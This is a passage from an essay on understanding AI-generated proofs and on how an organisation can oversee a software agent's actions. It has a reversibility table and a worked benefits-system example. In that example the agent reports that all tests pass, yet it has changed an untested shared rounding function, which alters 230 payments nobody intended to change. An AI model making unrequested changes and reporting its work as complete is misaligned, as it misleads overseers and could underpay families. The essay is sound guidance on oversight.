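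The experts wanted more than certainty. A proof can also provide insight, as the essay *Even more on AI and math* points out, but a Lean certificate does not. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) worked through the proof, reorganised it into four main steps, and explained how each relates to earlier research. They accepted weaker numerical bounds to keep the ideas clear. Their version shows that only one step uses the polynomial's degree, so the rest of the argument applies to a wider class of functions. They also describe a counterexample to a conjecture that two earlier researchers had proposed as a route to the result. Such knowledge helps people choose the next problem. The same month, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gave another argument.

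There are too few experts to do this for every result. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on one day in October, when almost no human had understood any of the proofs and only some of the proofs had Lean certificates. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz tried to read one and complained of unexplained "name dropping of previous work".

Software rarely comes with a statement as clear as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which fits in a paragraph and which experts had studied for more than a decade. Engineers can write machine-checked proofs about programs, but each proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that a benefits system never pays a negative amount doesn't show that it pays a family the correct amount.

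### Which actions need understanding first

An organisation can sort an agent's actions by what they could do to people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions by everyday consequences that people who can't read commands can understand, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. For each action, the responsible person can ask whether staff would notice a mistake and undo it before it hurt anyone. If not, the next question is whether someone can check the result before it takes effect, without relying on the agent's own report.

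| Action | Example | What the responsible person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can undo it in time | Editing code in a separate copy | A backup, a log and a tested way to restore the old version |
| Staff can't undo it in time, but can check the result first | Changing how a payment is calculated | A check the agent didn't write, and knowledge of what the check misses |
| Staff can neither undo it in time nor check it adequately | Sending confidential records to an outside company | Enough understanding to predict what will happen and what could go wrong |

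The same command can belong in different rows of the table. On the severity scale that Anthropic used to grade harmful actions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10, deleting records from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he lets the agent run without permission prompts on his own code but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

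Making an action reversible is often easier than understanding it fully. Software can keep deleted records for 90 days, or hold outgoing emails for an hour. The prompt should then show the user whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

### One change to a benefits system

Suppose a benefits agency pays a supplement for each child until the child's eighteenth birthday, and a new law extends it to the end of that school year. An engineer asks a software agent to update the agency's code. The agent takes 340 steps, changes 2,600 lines and reports that all 412 tests pass. Reading everything would take nearly nine hours.

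Before the agent starts, the engineer and a benefits officer write a one-page specification with twelve worked cases, including twins and a child who turns 18 on the last day of the school year. While writing it, the officer notices that the law is unclear about children who leave school early, and asks the agency's lawyers. The engineer gives the agent eight of the cases and holds back the other four as tests.

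The agent works in a separate copy with invented claimants, so nobody has to approve its 340 steps. The engineer then runs the old and new versions on last month's 40,000 payments, on a machine the agent can't reach. The new rule should change payments only for the 900 households with an eligible 18-year-old, but 1,130 payments differ. The engineer traces the other 230 to a shared rounding function that the agent had tidied up and that none of the 412 tests covered.

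Two of the update's actions need more care. It deletes the old end dates from the database and sends a letter to every affected household. The engineer reads the 60 lines that do this and changes them to keep the old dates for a year, so that the deletion can be undone. Nobody can recall a letter, so the officer reads it and checks the recipient list before it goes out.

A random 1 percent of households would include only about nine affected by the new rule, so the agency starts with 100 affected households and 300 others. For the first month, it pays each household the higher of the old and new amounts and agrees not to reclaim any difference. That way, a mistake costs the agency money instead of reducing a family's payment.

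The engineer also spends half an hour reading the 150 lines that calculate the supplement, and explains to a colleague, without the agent's help, what the program would do if a school changed its term dates. If the engineer can't explain it, the agency should delay the release until somebody can.
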